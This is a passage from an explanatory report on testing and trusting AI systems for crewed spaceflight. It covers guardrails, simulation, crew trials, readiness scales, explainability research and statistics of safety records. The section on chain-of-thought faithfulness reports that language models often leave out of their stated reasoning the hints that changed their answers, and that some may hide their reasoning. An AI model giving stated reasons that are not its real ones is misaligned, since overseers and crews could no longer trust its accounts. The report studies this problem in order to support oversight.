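The team also has to work out who has authority in each situation, how the crew takes over and how long that takes. One NASA crew member surveyed for Anderson's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (2026) said that the acceptable risk depends on whether the system could do serious damage faster than a person could reasonably prevent it. An override switch offers little protection against a system that can do damage that quickly.

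Engineers can cover that gap with a guardrail, which is separate software that blocks or changes dangerous commands, or hands control to a simpler program. For example, while NASA's Curiosity rover drives on Mars, software checks its state eight times a second and stops the rover if it tilts too far. Stopping is safe for a rover, but an aircraft in flight can't stop. A guardrail can also cause an emergency, as the A321's stall protection did when it acted on false data and pushed the nose down. A guardrail therefore needs the same tests as the system it protects, and the crew needs a way to switch it off. If the system could cause harm before the crew can take over, and no guardrail would prevent that harm, the project should stop here.

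### Analysis and simulation

Analysis means working out which failures would lead to which harms, and sometimes proving that a system can never cross a limit. A proof is very strong evidence because it covers every case that meets its assumptions. But according to Hobbs and colleagues, formal proofs about neural networks only work for small problems over short periods, which rules out most spacecraft control. The rest of the analysis depends on knowing what has gone wrong before, and *Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, by a team from several US agencies, calls for better records of anomalies in space systems. If analysis shows that one broken part could kill the crew and nothing would compensate for it, the designers should fix that before going further.

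Simulation can then try thousands of situations, and search programs can look for the ones in which the system does worst. The simulation should be closed-loop, meaning that each action changes what the system meets next. Spacecraft tests have often replayed recorded data instead. Suppose a driving program always steers one degree too far left. It looks nearly perfect when tested on a recording of somebody else's driving, because the recorded car stays on the road whatever the program does. In a closed-loop simulation, the same error takes the car off the road.

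A simulation can't reveal an effect that its developers left out. Testing should stop if the system crosses a safety limit under the stated conditions, or if the results depend on a detail of the simulator that nobody has checked against the real vehicle.

### Running on real hardware

Next, engineers run the system on the computer that will fly and connect that computer to the simulator. Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of simple simulations but only ten tests of this kind, which still exposed two problems. The network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, and the software had an error in how it calculated the commands.

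Hobbs and colleagues then ran eight tests with a copy of the satellite's attitude control board, the part that turns commands into movement. Hardware tests like these can reveal delays, bad connections and motors that respond differently from the model. Testers can also feed in faults, such as a stuck sensor, but the team had not yet done this. That would be a serious omission for a system with a crew on board, because the A321's computers went wrong only when sensors were faulty.

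Engineers may test a system that relies on cameras by mounting model satellites on robot arms. When one metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in space, an arm that is one centimetre out of place puts the satellite ten metres out of position, so the software has to cope with large errors. Hobbs and colleagues skipped this stage because their network did not use vision. No laboratory can fully reproduce the radiation, gravity and dust of space. If the hardware results differ from the simulator's and nobody can explain why, testing should stop, because the earlier simulations may also be wrong.

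### Adding people

A system that works well alone may still fail with a crew. Trials with people show whether they understand the display, notice bad advice and take over in time. Testers should plant some errors in these trials. In a study described in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, participants steer a simulated ship by hand, then supervise an autonomous passage in which the system makes a deliberately flawed decision.

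The surroundings should also become more realistic as the trials go on. In *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025) had seven analog astronauts, who take part in simulated space missions on Earth, question a spoken assistant called Harmony about problems such as a dislocated shoulder or a broken water supply. The first session took place in an ordinary room and the others at a desert station in Utah. In the last session, the crew were outdoors, tired and wearing spacesuits.

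The trial measured how people felt about using Harmony, which is little evidence of whether its first-aid advice was correct. Hilgers and colleagues had built a version that ran on the station's own computer, but during the mission they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo because it gave faster and more relevant answers. A crew near Mars would wait many minutes for a reply from a server on Earth, so it would need the local version.

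People in a trial know they will survive it, and few trials last long enough for them to become bored and careless. Even so, a crew that misses planted errors in a simulator is unlikely to catch real ones. The system should not advance if the crew misses those errors or does worse with the system than without it.

### Daphne-AT in the laboratory and in a habitat

Researchers at Texas A&M University built Daphne-AT to help astronauts deal with life-support faults when they are too far from Earth to get advice. It monitors readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide, warns the crew when one is out of range, suggests causes and finds the repair procedure. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test with 12 people, who had an average age of 25 and a background in science or engineering. Each faced five faults with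 the assistant and five without it.

Participants resolved an average of 4.1 of the five faults with Daphne-AT and 2.7 without it, and they took less time with the assistant. Their mental workload fell from 66 to 46 on a scale from 0 to 100. More than 70 per cent considered the assistant reliable and trustworthy.

The team then tested Daphne-AT in HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston where volunteers live through simulated missions. Eight crews of four, including engineers and pilots, each spent 45 days there. Texas A&M Engineering reports that this time Daphne-AT had no significant effect on how long people took to resolve faults.

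Daniel Selva, who led the research, thinks part of the difference comes from training and experience. The HERA crews had more time with the assistant and more chances to resolve different faults, and the researchers had a limited number of faults to give them. This is plausible because someone who already knows a repair gains little from being told how to do it. HERA crew members are also older and more qualified than the students. *When people start getting real* describes them as 30 to 55 years old, with advanced degrees in science or engineering.

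Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, report that speech recognition was also much worse in the habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. Crew members also needed to talk to the assistant while their hands were busy with equipment, but it did not yet support this. The team gave up on the conversational interface for that set of missions. The notes to TWiS's podcast interview with Selva, *More AI in Space*, also mention task complexity, interface design and the comparison with ordinary emergency charts.

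These two studies don't show how much of the difference training explains. The researchers could test this by giving students as much practice as the HERA crews had, or by giving a HERA crew an unfamiliar fault late in its mission. The second test would be more useful, since a crew on the way to Mars would most need help with unfamiliar faults. Eight crews are also too few to rule out a modest benefit.

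The trust scores do not settle the matter. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, used the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, with these results:

| Setting | People | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| HERA, working alone | 16 | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, working in a crew of four | 16 | 30.60 | 3.14 |

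Josan's abstract does not explain how she combined the 12 ratings, each from 1 to 7. If she reversed the distrust ratings and added all 12, the scale runs from 12 to 84, and every average is well below the midpoint of 48. If she added only the seven trust ratings, it runs from 7 to 49, and two of the averages are slightly above the midpoint of 28. The second reading better fits the laboratory participants' good opinion of the assistant, but it is a guess.

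The 4.7-point gap between the laboratory and the solo sessions in HERA could easily be due to chance. The gap between solo and group sessions is about as large, but the same 16 people gave both sets of scores, so its reliability depends on how consistently each person's trust rose. If the rise was real, people may have felt safer with the assistant because three colleagues were there to check its advice. The team has also tested whether explanations help, in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (2022).

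### Shadow running and limited use

In shadow running, the system receives live data and decides what it would do, but does not act. Operators compare its choices with their own. NASA used this method with AEGIS, software that picks out targets for Mars rovers to study. Operators let it do more and more of the planning before they let it carry out a plan. NASA first uploaded it to the Opportunity rover in December 2009, nearly six years after landing, when the main mission was over and the team was more willing to take risks. Curiosity has used it routinely since 2016, and it was part of Perseverance's main mission from the start.

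Shadow running shows how the system handles real data, with little danger as long as it cannot interfere with other software. But the test is no longer closed-loop. The system only encounters situations that the human operators steer into, so the program that always steers a degree too far left would look good again. If the system makes a choice that would have been dangerous, or often disagrees with the operators for reasons nobody can find, it should not go on to real control.

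Limited use starts with tasks where a mistake is recoverable. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to practise close flying with two real satellites 50 kilometres apart, using software that treats them as 1 kilometre apart. Early experiments with AI control of spacecraft have mostly dealt with pointing, and the 2026 team thinks this is probably because AI is simpler to train and safer to test on that task. A satellite may lose power or contact if it points the wrong way, but an error in moving it may cause a collision.

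In the team's own flight test, which also involved only pointing, the satellite's orientation was usually within 5 degrees of that in the ground simulations, with the largest differences just after big turns. The team reran the simulations after the flight from the satellite's actual starting position, so the comparison supports the simulator but was not a forecast. Limited use also provides too little data to show much about rare failures. If the system breaks a safety limit or does something that the ground tests cannot reproduce, the crew should go back to manual control and the engineers to an earlier stage.

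### Readiness levels

NASA has long rated technologies on a scale from 1, for a basic idea, to 9, for equipment proven on missions. In 2022 Hobbs and colleagues proposed two such scales for autonomous systems in space, one for a system's readiness and one for people's trust in it. They illustrated both with an imaginary neural network that docks one satellite with another.

| Level | Readiness: what the docking system has done | Trust: who finds its performance acceptable |
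|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exists as a concept | The designer, in principle |
| 2 | Docked a very simple model of a satellite | The designer, who also understands it |
| 3 | Handled movement and rotation in a basic simulation | A tester |
| 4 | Worked in a detailed simulation that includes contact | A tester, including in conditions likely to cause errors |
| 5 | Run in real time with stand-in vehicles on the ground | An operator, in a simulated setting |
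| 6 | Run on the real hardware with normal and abnormal inputs | An operator, in a relevant setting |
| 7 | Flown in orbit, practising on a simulated target | An operator, in real operations |
| 8 | Docked with a real satellite, asking permission at each phase | An operator, including in conditions known to cause errors |
| 9 | Succeeded on missions for several programmes | The whole community of operators |

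The separate scales for readiness and trust are useful because a system can be at different levels on each. If a system is at level 4 for readiness and level 8 for trust, its operators are overconfident in it. Level 8 for readiness and level 4 for trust suggests that they use it too little.

The scales are less useful for deciding when to stop testing. Level 4 requires a "relatively small but sufficient" number of scenarios but does not define "sufficient". The level 7 software entry repeats the level 3 entry and requires only early prototypes, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. Hobbs and colleagues call the scales a starting point for discussion.

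The trust scale also measures acceptance, which operators can give for bad reasons. From level 2 up, people must understand the system's performance as well as accept it, though with a learned system they may understand what it tends to do without knowing how. A project team that uses the scale should ask what evidence the operators had seen when they accepted the system. The team should also re-examine the system if even one operator refuses it for good reasons.

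### How aviation regulators treat learned components

Conventional aircraft software has to meet a standard called DO-178C, under which engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no line of code corresponds to "recognise the runway".

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that shifts much of the scrutiny to the data and the training. A developer has to define the conditions in which the component will work, show that the training data represent them, and keep separate data for the final test. The developer then has to check the trained model, and check it again once it runs on the aircraft's hardware. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that stop learning before they enter service. In November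 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for consultation.

In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. Engineers can test a fixed version before release, but one that changes needs continual checks. The agency also recommends starting with low-risk uses and tells developers not to personify AI, so that responsibility stays with people.

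Neither agency requires anyone to be able to follow every step inside a network. A certificate for a learned component would rest mainly on evidence about its data, tests and limits, so a crew should ask which conditions and which version of the component the certificate covers.

### What crews ask for

Anderson sent her survey to 123 people in NASA's offices for astronauts and analog astronauts. Twenty-seven started it and 25 finished, a response rate of about 20 per cent. She puts the margin of error at 17.6 percentage points, which assumes the respondents were typical, but they may have been unusually interested in AI. Only about three in ten respondents had been to space.

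None of the respondents wanted AI to make decisions with full autonomy, and nearly all wanted a human override available at all times. In one emergency scenario, 92 per cent wanted the system to be at least 99 per cent free of errors. An assistant that made one decision a day with 99 per cent accuracy would still make about nine errors on a 900-day mission. Up to 84 per cent wanted the system's decisions to be fully explainable, but one respondent would accept a system that could not explain everything if it had been shown to beat human performance.

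Every respondent wanted to take part in developing and training any system they would use. One asked for the AI to be "frozen" before launch so that engineers on Earth could check an identical version against the same scenarios. Another wrote that a crewmate who lied as confidently as current AI does would lose their place on the flight early in training.

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, analysed written comments from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships and sorted them into 12 concerns, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026). The officers wanted backup systems, manual control, enough crew, and a gradual introduction with people on board for a long time. Some wanted competent outsiders to assess the companies' proposals. One did not want to meet an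 autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it took the bad-weather route, as human crews do.

Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), found that these officers generally trust the automation they already have, and trust it more when it sails the ship in a way they regard as good seamanship. Those most committed to the profession were especially doubtful about future autonomous ships. Aalberg suggests that they may also fear their skills will count for less, but their requirements can still be sound.

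Testers could check many of the officers' concerns directly, for example by cutting all the power or simulating high waves. Other concerns are about work the navigation system was never meant to do. One officer asked who would do the maintenance, and another who would evacuate the passengers. The operator has to answer those questions before reducing the crew, however well the system steers.

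## Whether explanations make trust more accurate

Like the NASA respondents in Anderson's survey, researchers disagree about how much explanation a system must provide. Some argue that nobody should rely on a system for serious decisions without understanding it, while others argue that a good record of correct results is enough. Experiments can settle the narrower question of whether an explanation helps a person notice a wrong answer.

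### The case for understanding

The best-known argument for using models that people can understand comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) objects to building a model that nobody can follow and then a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model cannot match the first everywhere, or nobody would need the first. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

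An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race seemed to matter, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the simple model may have given weight to race only because it could not capture how COMPAS treats the other two.

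Rudin would rather use a model that people can read in the first place. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those answers at random, about 73 per cent of forms will contain a mistake. People can also see what readable rules leave out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this and so cannot correct for it.

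Rudin rejects the common belief that a readable model must be less accurate, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as a pressure or an age. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by reading the results, which exposed errors in the data. She concedes that deep learning has a large advantage with images, so her argument is strong for a system that monitors cabin pressure and oxygen but weaker for one that recognises runways.

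### The case for reliability

Medicine provides the best examples for the other side. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still are not sure why lithium steadies mood. Surgeons had a persuasive explanation for radical mastectomy, that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed it was false. If hospitals choose a readable system over a more accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed, and critics have called that preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer readable systems anyway, which gives designers a reason to build them, since a system helps nobody if doctors don't use it.

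In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) turned the case for reliability into a theory called computational reliabilism. Under this theory, someone who cannot check every step of a process can still be justified in believing its result if the process tends to produce true results. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes the next one more likely to be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

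A person also needs grounds for thinking that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four:

- verification and validation, which compare the program with its specification and its results with the world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree;
- the history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

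They had computer simulations in mind, and one of their examples of robustness compares two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy. Durán has since extended the theory to other algorithms. Agreement between two neural networks trained on the same photographs is weaker evidence, because both may have learned the same mistake.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the theory measures the reliability of the system alone, although beliefs come from the system and its user together. They describe a police officer who steers a rescue robot through a suspected bomb laboratory and sees "door, 100%" on the screen. A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the software's limits will look again. The reliability required also depends on how serious a mistake would be. They accept that a good track record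 can replace an explanation in some uses but doubt that it can in every sensitive one. Blackman, who reviewed the medical debate, likewise finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

A program for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows how the two sides differ in practice. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was correct because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, but using the program to decide whom to send home would have been disastrous. Its developers chose a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight on asthma. A defender of reliability can answer that nobody should have used the program for a decision it hadn't been tested on. Both responses are sound, but the second works only if somebody notices that the decision has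 changed, and a readable model makes this easier to notice. A track record is good evidence for the decisions and conditions it covers, so understanding a model is most useful outside them.

### Three things people call an explanation

An account of the mechanism describes how a system generally gets from input to action, which helps a crew when conditions change or a part breaks. The A321's pilots had no such account, though a page in the handbook could have given them one.

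An explanation of a single output helps the crew decide whether to accept it, as long as they can check the explanation against something else. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a result, often can't be checked this way. Rudin shows two for the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. They show which parts of the photograph influenced the network, but not how it used them to reach either label.

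A statement of limits or confidence indicates when a system is likely to be wrong, though not necessarily why. This helps the crew decide when to check an answer, ask for a second opinion or take over.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, against critics like Rudin, that even approximate explanations can help users understand what a system does and can make clinicians more accurate. Experiments can test these claims.

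### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest recent test, with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. The public judged whether moles were cancerous, and the doctors listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions. Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence level, alone or with similar images, a heat map or a paragraph written by a language model.

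According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), all the explanations made the public more accurate on average, largely because people deferred to an AI that was usually right. The language model's paragraphs improved the public's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Vague, generic paragraphs were often the most convincing. Xu said in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The doctors resisted wrong advice better than the public, and they did best when they saw the prediction without any explanation.

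Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. Suppose an assistant diagnoses 100 faults, each with two possible causes, and gets 90 right. The table compares how a crew does when it sees only the diagnoses and when it also sees explanations.

| | Diagnosis only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 85 | 90 |
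| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The explanations have made the crew readier to agree with the assistant but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even though they seem to have helped. If conditions changed so that the assistant was right half the time, and the crew still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, the crew would make about 69 correct decisions in every 100 without explanations and 59 with them.

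People also relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view. Buçinca and colleagues had already reported in 2021 that people over-rely less on advice if they must commit to a judgement before seeing it. HospiMedica reports that the skin study also suggests having users give their own judgement first.

Other studies of doctors have had mixed results. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), 28 clinicians worked on breast cancer cases, and fuller explanations did not always improve their trust or their diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a system's explanations made skin specialists more trusting and more confident, but more trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the system too little. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like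 explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, report better diagnoses as well, so explanations can help experts.

### Telling users about a system's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), tested a warning about limits. Each of 418 British adults rated 15 results from a program that checks photographs for melanoma, a skin cancer. Every screen showed a melanoma score, a heat map, and a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the program. The scores sometimes conflicted, as with one image that scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability.

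Beforehand, one group saw no example results, a second saw confident results, a third saw unconfident results, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the program's output.

The warned group trusted the results about 6 points out of 100 more than the group that had seen no examples. This is an odd effect for a warning, but the warning may not have caused it, since the warned group had also seen examples. Trust did not differ reliably between the warned group and its closest comparison, the group that saw one result of each kind without the warning.

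Ventura and colleagues also measured how far people's ratings were from six measures of the program's performance. For trust in individual results, the warned group differed reliably from the group without examples on three of the six. What people had read beforehand explained about 3 per cent of the variation in these gaps, while the set of 15 cases they saw explained about 31 per cent. Part of that 31 per cent would arise even if people never changed their ratings, because someone who rated every result at 70 would look well calibrated on some sets and badly calibrated on others. The sets explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. The researchers did not find that calibration improved as people worked through the 15 cases.

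Participants never had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning helps people catch errors. It does suggest that a general warning in a briefing has little effect. A warning about particular cases might do more. In the skin study, the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle but worse when an image had unusual features or irrelevant marks. Users could act on a warning that identified images with such features or marks.

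### Explanations in Daphne-AT

The team behind Daphne-AT, the assistant that helped people resolve faults faster in the laboratory but not in NASA's habitat, also tested explanations in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025). They divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an assistant of high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone worked with explanations in one session and without them in the other. With explanations, participants diagnosed faults better, understood the situation better, felt more confident in their answers and trusted the assistant more.

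The assistant's accuracy affected participants' performance, workload and confidence but had no significant effect on their trust. Trust rose when the assistant gave explanations but did not measurably follow how often it was right, the reverse of what calibration requires. However, only about ten people used the assistant at each level of accuracy, too few to rule out a real effect. Each person also used it at only one level, so they had nothing to compare it with. The improvement in diagnosis is encouraging, but it could come from accepting more right answers rather than rejecting more wrong ones.

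A follow-up, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), looked at cases in which the assistant was unsure. It compared a basic explanation, which described in words how likely each diagnosis was, with an advanced one that gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did worse when uncertainty was high, and the advanced explanations improved their performance most in those cases. A crew needs help most when the diagnosis is uncertain, so this is the most promising result for explanations on board a spacecraft. However, the advanced version combined a statement of confidence with a reason, so a designer cannot tell which helped.

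### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Language models can write a plausible reason for almost any answer. Many also show a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links such displays to cognitive deference, in which a clinician gives an AI's recommendation more weight than their own assessment. Deference is appropriate only if the recommendation is good and the clinician has grounds for accepting it. The chain of thought gives those grounds only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer, or if the clinician can check it independently.

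In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and looking at cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39 per cent. Both models are well out of date, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the problem seems to persist, since Axios's sources said that some unreleased models hide their reasoning. The test also detects only the influences that testers plant, so a model that mentioned every hint could still leave out other influences.

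A crew can use an assistant's stated reason without knowing whether it is the real reason for the answer. If the assistant diagnoses a frozen sensor because the reading has not changed since take-off, the crew can check the reading. If the reading has changed, they have good grounds to doubt the diagnosis. But they should not use the stated reason to predict what the assistant will do next time, because something else may have produced the answer.

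### Choosing an explanation and testing it

The kind of explanation to demand depends on the decision it has to support.

| The crew must decide | What to demand | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the system in new conditions | An account of the mechanism, or a model simple enough to read | Have the crew predict the system's behaviour in unfamiliar simulated conditions, then run them |
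| Whether to accept one answer | A reason they can check against another source | Plant wrong answers with convincing reasons and count how many the crew rejects |
| When to check the system or take over | Its known limits, and a confidence level for each answer | See whether answers marked 90 per cent are right nine times in ten, and whether the crew checks the doubtful ones |

If the crew will have no time to check an answer, an explanation shown with it cannot protect them. They should instead demand strong test results for those conditions and a separate guardrail.

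Testers should compare the same crew's decisions with and without explanations, using different faults of similar difficulty, and score the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong. It also helps to include some sham explanations, such as a fluent reason copied from a different fault. If the crew accepts answers with sham reasons as readily as answers with real ones, the explanations are persuading the crew without informing it.

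Testing whether explanations help takes more than a handful of planted errors. Suppose explanations cut the share of wrong answers that a crew accepts from 80 to 50 per cent. Testers would need about 40 planted errors with explanations and 40 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even this large improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance, assuming that each decision is independent. A single crew given that many errors would soon learn to expect them, so it is better to spread them over several crews and mix them with many correct answers. If the explanations make crews accept more wrong answers and do not improve their ability to tell right from wrong, the designers should remove them, even if the crews like them.

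## How much a record of safe operation proves

When a crew cannot follow how a system works and the system's explanations help little, the crew has to rely largely on the system's track record, meaning the logged successes and failures of a given version under known conditions. Even a clean record can be weak evidence of safety, because a system that fails once in a thousand uses will usually get through its first hundred without a failure.

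### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If this comes to less than 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising in a system that fails that often, so an assessor can reject that failure rate and any higher one with 95 per cent confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is about −*p*, so

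*n* ≈ 3 / *p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The imaginary diagnostic assistant's 200 correct calls support a claim that its error rate is at most 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. That is the highest rate still plausible given the record, whereas the earlier estimate of 0.5 per cent was the crew's average expectation. To support a claim of at most one error in a thousand, the assistant would need about 3,000 correct calls in a row. Each failure raises the number of calls needed to support a claimed error rate *p*, from 3/*p* with no failures to about 4.7/*p* after one, 6.3/*p* after two and 7.8/*p* after three.

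"95 per cent confidence" here means that a system worse than claimed would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

In 2013 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but software updates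 and new roads change both.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation authorities expect an airliner's critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340 years on a thousand computers running at once.

Two papers published in 1993 argued that no way of using test results gets around this problem. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the assessor has no other useful evidence, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about one half. A year of perfect operation therefore gives even odds of a second perfect year, and almost no support for a claim about the next hundred thousand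 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. Engineers can fit a curve to the falling number of failures as they fix bugs, and extend it into the future. But nobody can check that the curve still holds at one failure in a billion hours without waiting for failures at that rate. Engineers can also run two programs written by separate teams. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. But they may not fail independently, because different programmers make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. Engineers would have to count joint failures to show that they are rare enough, which would take as long as the original test.

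Testing can still prove modest claims. An assistant that is allowed to be wrong once in a hundred calls, on questions the crew can check, needs about 300 error-free trials, and a simulator can supply those in a few weeks. But when a single failure would kill people and the crew could do nothing about it, the assessor needs evidence from outside the test record.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

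Engineers usually know something before a test begins, such as how a safety system works or how it did in simulation. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the record, but the assessor normally has to supply a complete prior, a statement of how likely every possible failure rate is. Nobody can justify that much detail, and the conclusion depends heavily on the details when a test produces few or no failures.

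Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states a target failure rate *ε* and a confidence *θ*, formed before road testing, that the car meets it. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim the assessor wants to make, that the failure rate is no higher than *p*.

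For a record with no failures, this worst prior has just two points. If the car meets its target, the least favourable possibility is that it only just does so, with a failure rate of *ε*, since a better car would be even more likely to produce a clean record. If the car misses its target, the least favourable possibility is a rate just above *p*, because a car only slightly worse than the claim is the hardest to tell from a safe one. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence *c* that the claim is true after *n* clean miles:

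*c* = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For small failure rates, solving this for *n* gives

*n* ≈ ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*).

In the published example, *p* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *ε* is a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident that the car meets the target has odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent requires odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to multiply the odds by about 2.1. The natural logarithm of 2.1 is roughly 0.75, and dividing by *p* − *ε* gives 69 million miles.

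An assessor who starts only 10 per cent confident has odds of 1 to 9. They must grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. The same formula gives the values in between:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as people |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
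| 10% | 476 million |

The saving is real, but most of the confidence in the top row was there before the car drove any miles. Driving 69 million miles raises it only from 90 to 95 per cent, and an assessor who started at 95 per cent would need no miles. The size of the target matters much less than the starting confidence. Someone 90 per cent sure that the car is five times safer than people would need 86 million miles, not many more than for a car thought to be a hundred times safer.

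Under this method, the assessor can also never claim a rate below *ε*, however far the car drives, because the prior gives no reason to believe in one. A single death raises the distance required in the 90 per cent case from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have fewer than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the worst prior puts the good car at that limit, where a death would be almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the car being good. A higher minimum rate would reduce the miles required, so the assessor has to defend this assumption as well.

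### What could justify the prior

A car a hundred times safer than human drivers would have about one death in nine billion miles. No earlier model has driven far enough to show that it reached such a rate, so experience with earlier cars cannot directly support 90 per cent confidence that a car is this safe.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a guardrail separate from the learned software. The guardrail might only have to bring the car to a safe stop, and could be simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods. Formal proofs and automated tests of the whole car could add to that confidence.

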